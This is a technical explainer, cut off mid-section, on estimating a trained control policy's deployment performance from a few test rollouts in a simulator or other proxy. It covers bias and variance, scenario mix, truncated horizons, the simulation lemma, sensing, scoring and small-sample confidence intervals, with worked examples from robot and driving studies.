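# Estimating a control policy's deployment performance from a few test rollouts in a proxy environment

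## What is estimated and how the error splits into bias and variance

Policy evaluation estimates how well an automatic controller will do its job, such as steering a car, moving a robot arm or adjusting the dose in a medical device. A *policy* is the rule that the controller uses to map what it observes to what it does, and is usually a trained neural network. Engineers want to know a policy's performance before they put it to work, but often they can run it only a few times, in a simulator or on a test course. Their estimate then has two kinds of error, one from chance, because there are few runs, and one from the difference between the test setting and the setting where the policy will work.

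### Returns, values and the two environments

In reinforcement learning, which trains policies by reward, a *rollout* is one run of a policy from a start state to the end of the episode or to a fixed cut-off. Each step gives a reward, and the sum of the rewards is the *return*. Some designers discount the sum, multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean return is the success rate.

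The *value* $V(s)$ of a start state $s$ is the expected return of rollouts that begin there. The policy's expected return in a setting, $J$, is the average of $V(s)$ over that setting's start states, weighted by how often each occurs. A *scenario* is a start state together with the conditions of the run, such as the lighting or traffic.

The *deployment environment*, $D$, is where the policy will work, and the policy's expected return there, $J_D$, is its *deployment value*. The evaluator tests the policy in the *assessment environment*, $A$, a cheaper or safer setting such as a simulator, a test course or a restricted part of $D$. The expected return in $A$ is $J_A$, and the difference $J_A - J_D$ is the *representativeness gap*.

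A driving test has the same structure. According to the British government's page *What happens during the test*, a candidate drives for around 40 minutes. A companion page, *Driving test faults and your result*, gives the pass mark as no more than 15 minor faults and no serious or dangerous ones. A candidate who passes may then drive alone, at night, in snow and on roads outside the test route. Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025) use the same comparison in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a short test predicts a person's later driving reasonably well largely because human skill carries over smoothly from one situation to the next, and that a trained network's skill may not.

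### Why the tests are few and take place in a proxy

Most robotics studies report success rates from about 20 to 40 physical trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). Few trials can run in parallel, and somebody often has to reset the objects and record the result after each one. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) also cites hardware wear and the risk of the operation itself. Danger alone can be reason enough to start in a safer setting. *Standardized on-road tests assessing fitness-to-drive in people with cognitive impairments* (Bellagamba, Vionnet and colleagues, 2020), a review of such tests, notes that the examiner usually starts on a closed course, such as a parking lot, to check basic handling of the car before entering traffic.

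A simulator avoids most of these problems. The evaluator can run thousands of rollouts overnight, and a simulated crash breaks nothing. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out that evaluators can also sweep over controlled conditions with negligible extra effort, though they regard any simulator as an imperfect proxy and do not propose giving up physical trials.

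For one policy to run in both settings, their actions and states must be compatible. If the policy sends a steering angle and a braking force, the assessment environment has to accept both. The states also need a shared representation, so that the network receives inputs of the same form and meaning. Deshmukh and colleagues write these conditions as an identical action set in $A$ and $D$ and states that are vectors of the same dimension $d$. The physics, the rewards and the distribution of start states may all differ. For example, a simulated floor may have half the friction of the real one. Compatibility therefore guarantees only that the policy will run.

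### The error formula

Suppose the evaluator runs the policy $n$ times in $A$, drawing the start states independently from $A$'s own distribution, and averages the returns $G_1, \dots, G_n$:

$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i .$$

Every $G_i$ has mean $J_A$ and some variance $\sigma_A^2$, so $\hat{J}$ has mean $J_A$ and variance $\sigma_A^2/n$. The evaluator, however, wants $J_D$. The error splits into two parts,

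$$\hat{J} - J_D = (\hat{J} - J_A) + (J_A - J_D),$$

where the first bracket is chance and the second is a fixed number. Squaring both sides and taking the expectation produces a cross term, $2(J_A - J_D)\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{J} - J_A]$, which is zero because $\hat{J}$ is correct on average about $A$. What remains is the mean squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{J} - J_D)^2\big] = (J_A - J_D)^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{n}.$$

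The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. More rollouts reduce only the variance, which falls as $1/n$ only if the rollouts are independent. Rollouts that share a miscalibrated camera are not independent.

If a robot policy succeeds in 90% of rollouts in the simulator and would succeed in 80% in deployment, the simulator's estimate has a bias of 0.10, or 0.0100 when squared. The variance of a single rollout with success rate $p$ is $p(1-p)$, here $0.90 \times 0.10 = 0.09$, so the average of twenty simulated rollouts has variance $0.09/20 = 0.0045$. Adding the squared bias and the variance gives a mean squared error of 0.0145, and its square root, the typical size of the error, is 0.12. With more simulated rollouts, the typical error approaches 0.10 but does not fall below it, because the bias remains.

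Trials in deployment have no gap, so their error comes only from variance, which is $0.80 \times 0.20 = 0.16$ per trial. The average of sixteen trials has a mean squared error of $0.16/16 = 0.01$, the same as unlimited simulation. The last column of the table gives the number of deployment trials with the same expected error as each simulated test.

| Rollouts in $A$ | Squared gap | Variance term | Typical error | Equivalent trials in $D$ |
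|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0100 | 0.0180 | 0.167 | 5.7 |
| 9 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.141 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 0.0100 | 0.0045 | 0.120 | 11.0 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0009 | 0.104 | 14.7 |
| unlimited | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.100 | 16.0 |

With nine or more rollouts, the gap accounts for at least half of the squared error, and going from 20 rollouts to 100 is worth fewer than four physical trials. These figures depend heavily on the size of the gap. If the gap had been 0.02, unlimited simulation would have been worth 400 physical trials.

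In general, $n$ rollouts in $A$ beat $m$ trials in $D$ when

$$\frac{\sigma_D^2}{m} - \frac{\sigma_A^2}{n} > (J_A - J_D)^2,$$

that is, when the variance saved exceeds the squared bias incurred. Mahboob and colleagues prove a condition of the same shape for a more elaborate estimator, which gives unequal weights to the physical trials. Theirs beats the plain average if and only if the reduction in variance is larger than a squared bias penalty.

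The evaluator can estimate the variance term from the spread of the simulated returns, but can't estimate the gap from them. Eighteen successes in twenty simulated rollouts look the same whether $J_D$ is 0.90 or 0.50. For this reason, Badithela and colleagues object that performance bounds based on simulation alone can be biased, however many simulations are used. To learn about the gap, the evaluator needs trials in $D$, older data or an assumption about how $A$ and $D$ are related.

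Both problems appear in records of the British driving test. The variance is visible in a retest study conducted at 20 test centres in November and December 1998 (Baughan and Simpson, 1999, *Consistency of driving performance at the time of the L-test*). *Driving Tests* (Baughan and Sexton, 2001) reports that of 366 candidates who took the test twice within a few days, 64% got the same result both times, 20% failed and then passed, and 16% passed and then failed. Examiners who sat in the same car agreed closely, so Baughan and Sexton attribute most of the inconsistency to the candidates, many of whom were only just good enough to pass on a good day. In their simple model, serious errors occur at random at a steady rate and a single one means failure. A candidate who averages one such error per test would get the same result twice only 53% of the time, while one who averages four would do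 so 96% of the time. One remedy they consider is a longer test, which is analogous to a larger $n$.

In their second study, which bears on the gap, Baughan and Sexton matched the test records of 29,559 new drivers with the accidents those drivers reported from their first six months on the road. The number of minor faults in the test was unrelated to the number of accidents among men, and only weakly related among women. After adjustment for age, mileage and driving in the dark, drivers with many faults did seem less safe, but they also drove less, and less often at night. Test faults did reflect a real difference in skill, but the drivers' own choice of scenarios hid it in the unadjusted accident counts. The evidence is limited because the accidents are self-reported and the sample contains only people who had passed. Faults and accidents are also different units, so these records can't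 be used to calculate $J_A - J_D$.

### Average, per-start value, ranking or rare failure

How much a gap matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Suppose the bias is constant, so the simulator overestimates every policy's performance by 0.10 in every scenario.

An evaluator who wants to know the average performance $J_D$ gets an estimate that is off by the full 0.10. If release requires a success rate of at least 0.85, the policy in the running example passes in simulation when it should fail. Subtracting the bias would correct the error, but the evaluator would need to know the size of the bias already.

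Sometimes the evaluator wants the value from each start state, not just the average. The robot might always succeed when the cup stands upright and succeed in 60% of runs when it lies on its side. If the two cases are equally common, a predictor that returns 0.80 for both has the average exactly right but is off by 0.20 in each case. Accurate values for each start state, however, do give an accurate average, because Deshmukh and colleagues, who train policies to be easy to evaluate, prove that the squared error in the average never exceeds the mean squared error across start states. A constant bias makes these values wrong too, but it doesn't change their order, so the evaluator would still learn that the fallen cup is the harder case.

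A bias that is the same for every policy does not affect their ranking, because it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Li and colleagues design their simulator for ranking, so they want a policy that does better on the real robot to also do better in simulation, but they do not require the success rates to match. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the same reasoning in healthcare, to estimates made from data that another policy collected. Because the goal is to pick a good policy from a set of candidates, the paper reports rank correlation and the loss from choosing the wrong candidate instead of mean squared error.

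Bias cancels in a comparison only if it is the same for every policy, and often there is no reason why it should be. Suppose a second policy scores 0.85 in the simulator. If its deployment value is 0.75, the simulator has ranked the pair correctly. But if this policy relies less on whatever the simulator gets wrong, its deployment value might be 0.83, and the ranking would be reversed. Variance does not cancel. With 20 independent rollouts for each policy, the observed difference between 0.90 and 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.10, twice the difference itself. A ranking may also not be enough, since the best of several candidates can still be unfit for use. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes this point about real-world release, where an absolute measure may be necessary to judge cost and danger.

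The probability of a rare failure is the hardest target to estimate. As Mahboob and colleagues note, if the score records only whether a run failed, its mean is the failure probability, and the formula above applies unchanged. But suppose the policy fails once in 1,000 runs in $D$ and once in 10,000 in $A$. The gap of 0.0009 would be negligible in a success rate, but it makes the estimated risk too low by a factor of ten. Variance is just as serious a problem. Twenty trials in $D$ itself would contain no failures 98% of the time, and reducing the standard error to a tenth of the failure probability would take about 100,000 trials.

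### Solving a simulator and using it as a proxy

This analysis assumes that the simulator is a proxy for the deployment environment. In the position paper *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) argue that researchers often leave unclear whether they are using the simulator this way or trying to solve the simulator itself. An engineer who looks for the best controller in a simulated wastewater plant in order to judge the plant's design is solving the simulator. The engineer wants to know $J_A$ itself, so the representativeness gap doesn't matter. Other researchers use the simulator as a proxy because experiments in deployment are too onerous. For them, a score of 0.90 is useful only to the extent that it is informative about $J_D$.

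The paper gives different rules for the two uses. Someone solving a simulator may run many copies at once, return the program to any chosen state, try several outcomes of the same action and report the best policy found along the way. None of this is possible in a real plant, so a faithful proxy for learning there should use one copy, without such resets, and count all the reward the learner collects, including losses from exploration. In one experiment, a learning algorithm called PQN was much slower with a single copy of a small arcade game than with 128. In another, the authors periodically froze two learning algorithms and tested them in fresh rollouts. The test scores were higher than the returns the algorithms had earned while learning, although the authors describe the difference as not very big in the environments they chose.

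Their argument concerns controllers that keep learning after release. They exclude the practice of training a policy in a realistic simulator and then deploying it, though they acknowledge in a footnote that some researchers may want to know how good a policy would be if learning stopped. For such a frozen policy, rollouts without learning measure the right quantity. Running copies in parallel does not change the expected return, and neither do resets, as long as the start states keep their intended distribution. A controller that keeps learning has no single $J_D$ because its performance changes with every update, so twenty rollouts of the current version are evidence only about that version.

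## How the assessment differs from deployment and what each difference does to the estimate

The representativeness gap $J_A - J_D$ is the net effect of all the differences between the test and the later deployment. Only the actions and the format of the states have to match. The start states, rollout length, discount factor, dynamics, rewards, sensor readings, behavior of other agents and the policy's use of randomness can all differ. A difference adds bias if it shifts the expected result, and variance if it makes the results scatter more between rollouts.

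### Start states and scenario mix

Suppose a self-driving car completes 95% of daytime trips and 70% of night trips without a serious error, and that these rates are the same on the test course as on the road. In deployment, 60% of trips take place by day and 40% at night, so the deployment value is $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.70 = 0.85$. The test team prefers daylight and runs 18 of its 20 rollouts by day. The expected result of the test is then $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.70 = 0.925$, which is too high by 0.075 even though the course reproduces each condition perfectly. In general, if $w_A(c)$ and $w_D(c)$ are the shares of condition $c$ in the two settings and $V(c)$ is the policy's mean return in that condition, the bias is

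$$J_A - J_D = \sum_c \big(w_A(c) - w_D(c)\big)\, V(c).$$

It is zero if the shares match, or if the policy does equally well in every condition.

The team can correct the estimate by weighting each condition's success rate by its share of deployment. This removes the bias but increases the variance, because the night rate now counts for 40% of the result and comes from only two rollouts. The reweighted estimate has a typical error of 0.133, compared with 0.094 for the plain average, including its bias. If the team keeps running nine day rollouts for every night rollout, reweighting gives the smaller typical error only after about 50 rollouts. If the team had instead run 12 of its 20 rollouts by day and 8 by night, the typical error would have been 0.075, with no bias.

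If all 20 rollouts take place by day, reweighting cannot help. The night success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so the deployment value could be anything from 0.57 to 0.97, and a thousand more daytime rollouts would barely change that range. Reweighting also requires the team to know the shares of day and night in deployment, and it requires the night rollouts to resemble night in deployment, which rollouts on a floodlit test course may not. Importance sampling extends reweighting to scenarios drawn from a continuous distribution, and it also fails for conditions the test never samples.

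Testers tend to choose easy scenarios because they are safer and more convenient, which usually makes the policy look better than it is. A tester who looks for failures and fills the test with hard cases makes it look worse. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) describes a simulated test suite for a low-cost robot arm that moves household objects on command. Hickok checked that every object was graspable and that every layout left enough room for success, so that a failure would reflect the policy. Objects and layouts on a real kitchen table are not checked this way. The overall score also gives equal weight to 15 combinations of task and object novelty, although performance varies greatly among them. InternW0-Δ, one of the two best learned policies, successfully places one object next to another 72% of the time if the objects appeared in its training data, but only 18% of the time if they belong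 to unfamiliar classes. Its success rate for a particular user therefore depends heavily on how many of that user's objects are unfamiliar to it.

Using the same start states for every assessment removes one source of variance but makes the bias harder to notice. In their experiments, Deshmukh and colleagues sample five start states from the rollouts of an ordinary trained policy. Repeated assessments from those five states would agree more closely than assessments from freshly sampled states, but they would all share the same bias.

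Researchers have to eliminate differences in the objects' starting positions before they can study the other sources of the gap between proxy and deployment performance. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), a program overlays the simulated start image on the live camera picture, and an operator moves the real objects until the two match.

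### Shortened horizon and changed discount

Test rollouts are often shorter than deployment episodes. If every reward lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the discounted value of a policy that runs indefinitely lies between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. A test that stops after $H$ steps omits at most

$$\sum_{t=H}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_{\max} = \gamma^H \, \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

which is a fraction $\gamma^H$ of the whole range. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, use this inequality to work out how many steps are enough for a given accuracy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, stopping after 25 steps can omit 78% of the value range and stopping after 10 steps can omit 90%. To bring the possible loss below 1%, the test would need 459 steps.

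These are upper limits. A 25-step test misses exactly 78% of the value of a policy that earns the same reward at every step, but none of the value of a policy that earns all its reward in the first 25 steps. Truncation can therefore change the ranking of two policies by favouring the one that earns its reward earlier.

Cutting a rollout short underestimates the policy's value if later rewards are positive, and overestimates it if the failures come later. A controller that fails with probability 0.001 at each step survives a 25-step test 97.5% of the time, but completes a 1,000-step deployment episode only 37% of the time. The variance of a single rollout falls from 0.23 to 0.024, so the short test looks more precise even though its estimate is too high by 0.61. An evaluator can often detect the problem by letting a few rollouts run longer and checking whether the result still changes with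 $H$.

A different discount factor adds a second distortion. Deshmukh and colleagues run assessments of 10 steps in arcade games and 25 steps in simulated robot tasks, without discounting, while full episodes in the robot tasks last 1,000 steps. Suppose the deployment discount is 0.99 and the policy earns a reward of 1 at every step. The undiscounted 25-step return is 25. With the deployment discount, those steps are worth 22.2, and an unlimited horizon is worth 100. Leaving out the discount therefore raises the estimate by 2.8, while stopping after 25 steps lowers it by 77.8. An average of such returns is not on the same scale as the deployment value. Deshmukh and colleagues instead give the returns to a trained predictor that outputs deployment values.

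The assessment can also count time differently from deployment. One controller in Hickok's study is an agent in which a language model writes control code and leaves the grasping to a learned policy. While the model computes, the simulator pauses and the physical arm holds still, so the limit of 30 seconds, or 75 for the longest task, counts only control time. The agent's median physical rollout took 197 seconds of wall-clock time. Since 16 of its 45 rollouts failed, at least 7 of the 29 successes took 197 seconds or longer. A user who needs the job done in 75 seconds would count those as failures.

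### Dynamics and the simulation lemma

The assessment environment may also respond differently to the same action, because of wrong friction or mass, or a motor that reacts too quickly. The standard result on how such errors affect the value is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced. It measures the difference in dynamics by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the policy's next-state distributions in $D$ and in $A$. Let $\varepsilon_R$ be the largest difference in expected reward for one step, with rewards between 0 and 1. For every start state $s$,

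$$|V_D(s) - V_A(s)| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses this form, with $\epsilon_T/2$ in place of $\delta$.

The proof uses the fact that the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In matrix form, $V_D = R_D + \gamma P_D V_D$, and likewise for $A$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

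$$V_D - V_A = (R_D - R_A) + \gamma (P_D - P_A) V_D + \gamma P_A (V_D - V_A).$$

The rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon_R$. Values lie in an interval of length $1/(1-\gamma)$, so moving a share $\delta$ of the probability to other states changes the expected next value by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. If $\Delta$ is the largest gap over all states, then $\Delta \le \varepsilon_R + \gamma\delta/(1-\gamma) + \gamma\Delta$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma.

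Errors in the dynamics can do far more damage than errors of the same size in the reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the value range is 100. A reward error of 0.01 per step can shift the value by at most 1, but for a transition error of 0.01 the bound is 99, or nearly the whole range. Lobel and Parr show that the second figure is too pessimistic. The proof allows a fresh share $\delta$ of the probability to go astray at every step, as if the part that had already gone astray could do so again, and the total eventually exceeds all the probability there is. They track the overlap of the two state distributions instead, which after $t$ steps is still at least $(1-\delta)^t$. The resulting bound is

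$$|V_D(s) - V_A(s)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)},$$

which is 50 in this example. No tighter bound is possible under the same assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a pair of two-state environments that reaches it exactly.

The overlap argument also produces a bound on success rates over a fixed number of steps $T$. Imagine running the policy in both environments from the same start state, with the random draws coordinated so that the two copies make the same move whenever possible. At each step they separate with probability at most $\delta$, so they are still together after $T$ steps with probability at least $(1-\delta)^T$. As long as they stay together they have the same outcome. If both environments use the same start states and the same success rule, it follows that

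$$|J_A - J_D| \le 1 - (1-\delta)^T .$$

With $\delta = 0.001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the bound is 0.63. The controller that fails with probability 0.001 at each step reaches this bound if the simulator leaves out the fault, because its success rate is then 1 in simulation and 0.37 in deployment. For the finite-horizon case, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) also first bounds the difference in value by the distance between the distributions of whole trajectories, and then breaks the difference down into errors at each step.

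### When errors in the dynamics cancel

Such bounds are rarely useful in practice. Suppose a policy has a success rate of 0.90 in the simulator and needs 0.85 in deployment. For episodes of 1,000 steps, the bound guarantees 0.85 only if $\delta$ is below about 0.00005, meaning that next-state probabilities in the simulator match those in deployment to within 1 in 20,000 at every state. Confirming such a match would take far more deployment data than measuring the success rate directly.

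Total variation also ignores how far apart physical outcomes are. If a braking car always stops at 20.00 metres in the simulator and at 20.01 metres on the road, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1, its maximum, and the bound allows any error. For continuous states, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) recommends distances that account for how far apart the outcomes are. It also gives the example of a room where a television shows static. A simulator that omits the static produces a very different distribution over observations from the real room, yet it assigns every policy the correct value. An evaluator needs correct values only for the policies under test, which is a weaker requirement than the physical likeness that engineers seek in a "digital twin".

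The bound is loose partly because it uses the largest error in any state, including states that the policy never reaches. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that instead averages the total variation distance over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in the simulator. This tightens the bound if the errors are mostly in other states and actions. But this version still treats every error as harmful, because the distance does not show the direction of an error.

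An exact identity keeps the sign. Jamieson, in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, a university lecture, states it in matrix form. If the rewards are the same in both environments, it amounts to

$$V_D(s_0) - V_A(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t+1}\, \mathbb{E}_A\Big[\sum_{s'} \big(P_D(s' \mid s_t, a_t) - P_A(s' \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\, V_D(s')\Big].$$

The expectation is over the states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ that the policy produces in the assessment. The inner sum is how much the wrong dynamics change the expected value of the next state at that step. An error that replaces one state with another of equal value contributes nothing, so the missing static is harmless. If the simulated gripper slips too rarely and the simulated objects are too heavy, the two errors contribute terms with opposite signs, which partly cancel. How much they cancel depends on the policy, because a different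 policy visits different states, which changes the weight each error gets.

Many simulator errors barely change the value because the policy can correct for them through feedback. If a simulated gust pushes the car two centimetres too far to the left, a competent policy steers back, so the displaced state has almost the same value as the original. Errors accumulate when the policy can't recover from them, as when an object rolls off the table. A simulator's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the error in the estimate. Dann and colleagues point out that a model may be 99% accurate on average and still get a single decisive transition wrong, and that a policy trained in the simulator may learn to exploit that error.

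In Hickok's physical trials, some differences in outcome between simulation and reality cancelled out, but a net bias remained. Each of five controllers ran with the same weights on the same 45 layouts in simulation and on the real arm. Of the 225 pairs of runs, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only in reality. The success rates reflect only the net difference of 47 pairs, which averages 21 percentage points and ranged from 9 to 31 points across controllers. Hickok attributes much of the failure on the bin tasks to the real plastic bin, which was far lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place. One policy, GR00T N1.7, put a single object into the bin in all nine simulated runs but only three of nine real ones. Many of the larger objects were also scaled down in the simulator, to 0.7 to 0.9 times their real size.

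Hickok concludes that simulated success rates should be read as an upper bound, but that advice does not apply to other simulators. In *SimFoundry* (2026), which generates simulated scenes automatically, policies did much worse in simulation than in reality. On a dish-stacking task, three policies had success rates of 100%, 100% and 40% in reality, but 34%, 64% and 0% in simulation. On a task of putting away a marker pen, one policy scored 48% in reality and 4% in simulation.

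Training data may explain part of the contrast. Hickok fine-tuned the learned policies only on simulated demonstrations, so the real arm was new to them. *SimFoundry* reports that most policies did poorly in another simulator, PolaRiS, particularly on tasks for which they had been fine-tuned on real data. Both results are consistent with policies doing better in the setting their training data came from, though neither study isolates that cause.

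### Sensing and rendering

If the simulated camera image differs from the real one, the policy may choose a different action in the same physical situation, even if the simulated physics is perfect. Suppose the image difference changes the policy's action probabilities by at most $\eta$ in total variation, and the next-state distribution for each action differs by at most $\delta$. The overall next-state distributions then differ by at most $\delta + \eta$, and the bounds above apply to this sum. Even a small change in the image can make $\eta$ large if it causes the network to misidentify an object.

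Hickok's suite includes 178 episodes with backgrounds and robot colours that were absent from the training data. On these episodes, the success rates of two policies, LaWAM and ImageWAM, fell from 39% and 43% overall to 18% and 34% respectively. Galaxea 0.5 and GR00T N1.7 kept their overall success rates. The 178 episodes are a subset of the full test, not a repeat of the same layouts, so a harder mix of tasks could account for some of the decline, but this is less likely to be the main reason because two policies were unaffected. A rendering error can thus halve one policy's score and leave another's unchanged, so comparing the two policies would not cancel the error.

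Visual differences can bias the estimate in either direction, depending on which images the policy was trained on. Clean simulated images lead to an overestimate for a policy trained on them, while a policy trained on real photographs may fail in the simulator because the images look artificial. A constant fault, such as a camera mounted at the wrong angle, adds bias. Flicker and sensor noise that change from step to step add variance, and may also add bias if they cause mistakes. Physical trials, too, can miss the visual variation found in deployment. Hickok kept the lighting and camera fixed in a single room, so the spread of the real results doesn't include variation between rooms. Repeating the same layouts with different lighting, textures and camera positions would show how sensitive a policy is to these changes.

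### Other agents

Drivers, pedestrians, co-workers and patients are part of the environment, so in principle the transition probabilities include their behaviour. Unlike friction, they respond to the policy. If a simulator replays recorded traffic, the other cars do not react to the car under test. When that car merges into a gap, the car behind it keeps its recorded speed and may hit it, even though a real driver would have braked. This makes the performance estimate too pessimistic. Scripted drivers who always give way make it too optimistic.

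A simulator with one standard driver can also underestimate variance, because real drivers range from timid to aggressive. People may change their behaviour once they know the policy. For example, pedestrians who learn that a car always stops may begin to step out in front of it, so the deployment value changes over time even though the policy stays the same.

Tests on public roads can have an extra agent, such as the professional drivers ready to take over in the real-world tests that Deshmukh and colleagues mention. A takeover ends the rollout before anyone knows whether a crash would have followed, so the evaluator has to decide how to count it. An evaluator can find out how much other agents' behaviour affects the score by running the same scenarios with several models of that behaviour and comparing the results.

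### The reward or success measure

Two physically identical settings can still differ in how runs are scored. In simulation, Hickok's program scores each run from the exact positions of the objects. A success condition must hold for five seconds, and the robot counts as touching an object if it presses on it with more than 0.05 newtons. On the real arm, an operator applies the same rules by observation and can't see whether a contact exceeds 0.05 newtons. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation* says that human scoring in general is tedious and introduces bias.

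Scoring errors shift the measured success rates of some policies more than others. Suppose an operator mistakenly passes 10% of failures and fails 2% of successes. A policy with a true success rate $p$ then has an expected score of $0.98p + 0.10(1-p)$. For $p = 0.80$ this is 0.804, so the mistakes nearly cancel, but for $p = 0.50$ it is 0.54. Generous scoring in deployment makes the simulator look less optimistic than it is. Independent slips add some noise as well as bias, while a consistently misread rule adds only bias. Having two people score the same recordings reveals the slips, and applying the automatic rule to tracked positions of the real objects reveals a misread rule.

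A measure can also be too coarse to reveal a gap. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) notes that finer measures capture progress and failure modes that a binary success rate misses. A robot that drops the cup just short of the shelf and one that never moves both score 0. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) therefore proposes comparing both success rates and trajectories between simulation and reality. If a robot lifts an object into the bin in simulation but pushes it over the rim in reality, the success rates may match, but a taller bin would make them differ.

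### Randomness inside the policy

Many policies sample their actions from a distribution that the network computes, which adds variance to each rollout. Sampling adds no bias if the policy samples in the same way in the test and in deployment. However, Vandergrift and colleagues describe the common practice of pausing training to measure the "greedy" policy, which always takes the action it rates highest. If the deployed version samples its actions, the test has measured a different policy. Greedy testing will often overestimate deployment performance because it leaves out occasional poor actions, but randomness helps in some tasks, for instance by freeing a robot that is stuck.

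Randomness also makes a simulator look worse than it is when the evaluator compares single runs. If the policy succeeds on a layout with probability 0.7 in both settings, two independent runs agree with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, so even a perfect simulator would disagree with reality 42% of the time. Hickok ran each layout once per setting, and the two outcomes agreed in 56% to 91% of pairs across the five controllers. Some of the disagreement must be due to chance, but chance alone would split the 67 mismatched pairs about evenly, and the actual split was 57 to 10. Running each scenario several times in each setting would separate the policy's randomness from the gap between simulator and reality.

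The table lists the usual direction of each bias, where "up" means that the assessment overestimates the policy's deployment performance.

| Source | Bias and its usual direction | Effect on variance | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start states and scenario mix | Up if the test favours easy conditions, down if it seeks out hard ones | A narrow mix hides variation; reweighting a rare condition adds variance | Success rates differ between conditions |
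| Shortened horizon | Down if later rewards are missing, up if later failures are | Usually lower | The result changes as rollouts get longer |
| Changed discount | Up if the test discounts positive rewards less, down if it discounts them more | Rises with the weight on later rewards | Recomputing the same rollouts with the deployment discount changes the result |
| Dynamics | Either way: up in Hickok's trials, down in *SimFoundry* | Either way | Matched scenarios fail mostly in one setting |
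| Sensing and rendering | Often up if the policy trained on simulated images, down if on real ones | Sensor noise adds variance | Scores change with lighting, texture or camera position |
| Other agents | Up if they always give way, down if they cannot react | Too low if all behave alike | Scores change with the model of their behaviour |
| Reward or success measure | Either way, depending on who or what scores more generously | Random scoring slips add some | Two scorers, or a scorer and a program, disagree on the same run |
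| Randomness inside the policy | None if the policy samples in the same way; often up if only the test is greedy | Adds variance to every rollout | Repeated runs of one scenario have different outcomes |

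## How much a few rollouts establish about the assessment environment

Rollouts in the assessment environment are direct evidence about $J_A$, the policy's expected result there. A few rollouts are enough to compute a confidence interval for $J_A$, but the interval does not account for the representativeness gap. The intervals in this section are valid for small samples if the rollouts are independent and their scenarios all come from the same distribution.

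### Success rates from a few rollouts

Suppose a policy succeeds in 18 of 20 rollouts. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the success rates that are compatible with this count. Its lower limit $p_L$ is the success rate at which 18 or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which 18 or fewer would have that probability:

$$\sum_{i=18}^{20}\binom{20}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{20-i}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{18}\binom{20}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{20-i}=0.025.$$

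The solutions are 0.68 and 0.99. The test is therefore compatible with both a policy that fails almost a third of the time and one that fails once in a hundred runs. The 95% means that, whatever the true success rate is, at least 95% of such tests would produce an interval that contains it.

Other intervals are somewhat narrower than Clopper-Pearson but have weaker guarantees. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which tests automatically generated robot policies, uses the Wilson interval, a common approximation. For 10 successes in 10 trials, the Wilson interval is 0.72 to 1.00, while the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.69 to 1.00. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, list Wilson's among the methods that may not reach their stated confidence. For example, if the true success rate is 0.983, the Wilson interval from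 ten rollouts excludes it whenever any rollout fails, so the interval contains the true rate only 84% of the time.

*Memory Without Curation* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach. It assumes that all success rates are equally likely before the test and plots how likely each is afterwards. For 18 successes in 20 rollouts, the central 95% of that distribution runs from 0.70 to 0.97. Unlike a confidence interval, this range has a 95% probability of containing the policy's success rate, given the starting assumption. An evaluator with reason to distrust the policy would make a different assumption and get a different range.

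All these intervals narrow slowly. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated test suite for robots, runs ten episodes per task and puts the uncertainty for a single task at about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 0.5. It recommends at least 100 episodes for claims about individual tasks, enough to reduce the uncertainty to about 10 points. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives the same figure for physical trials.

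### When no rollout fails

If a policy fails with probability $q$, it completes $n$ independent rollouts without a failure with probability $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $q$ is the value at which such a clean record has a probability of 5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

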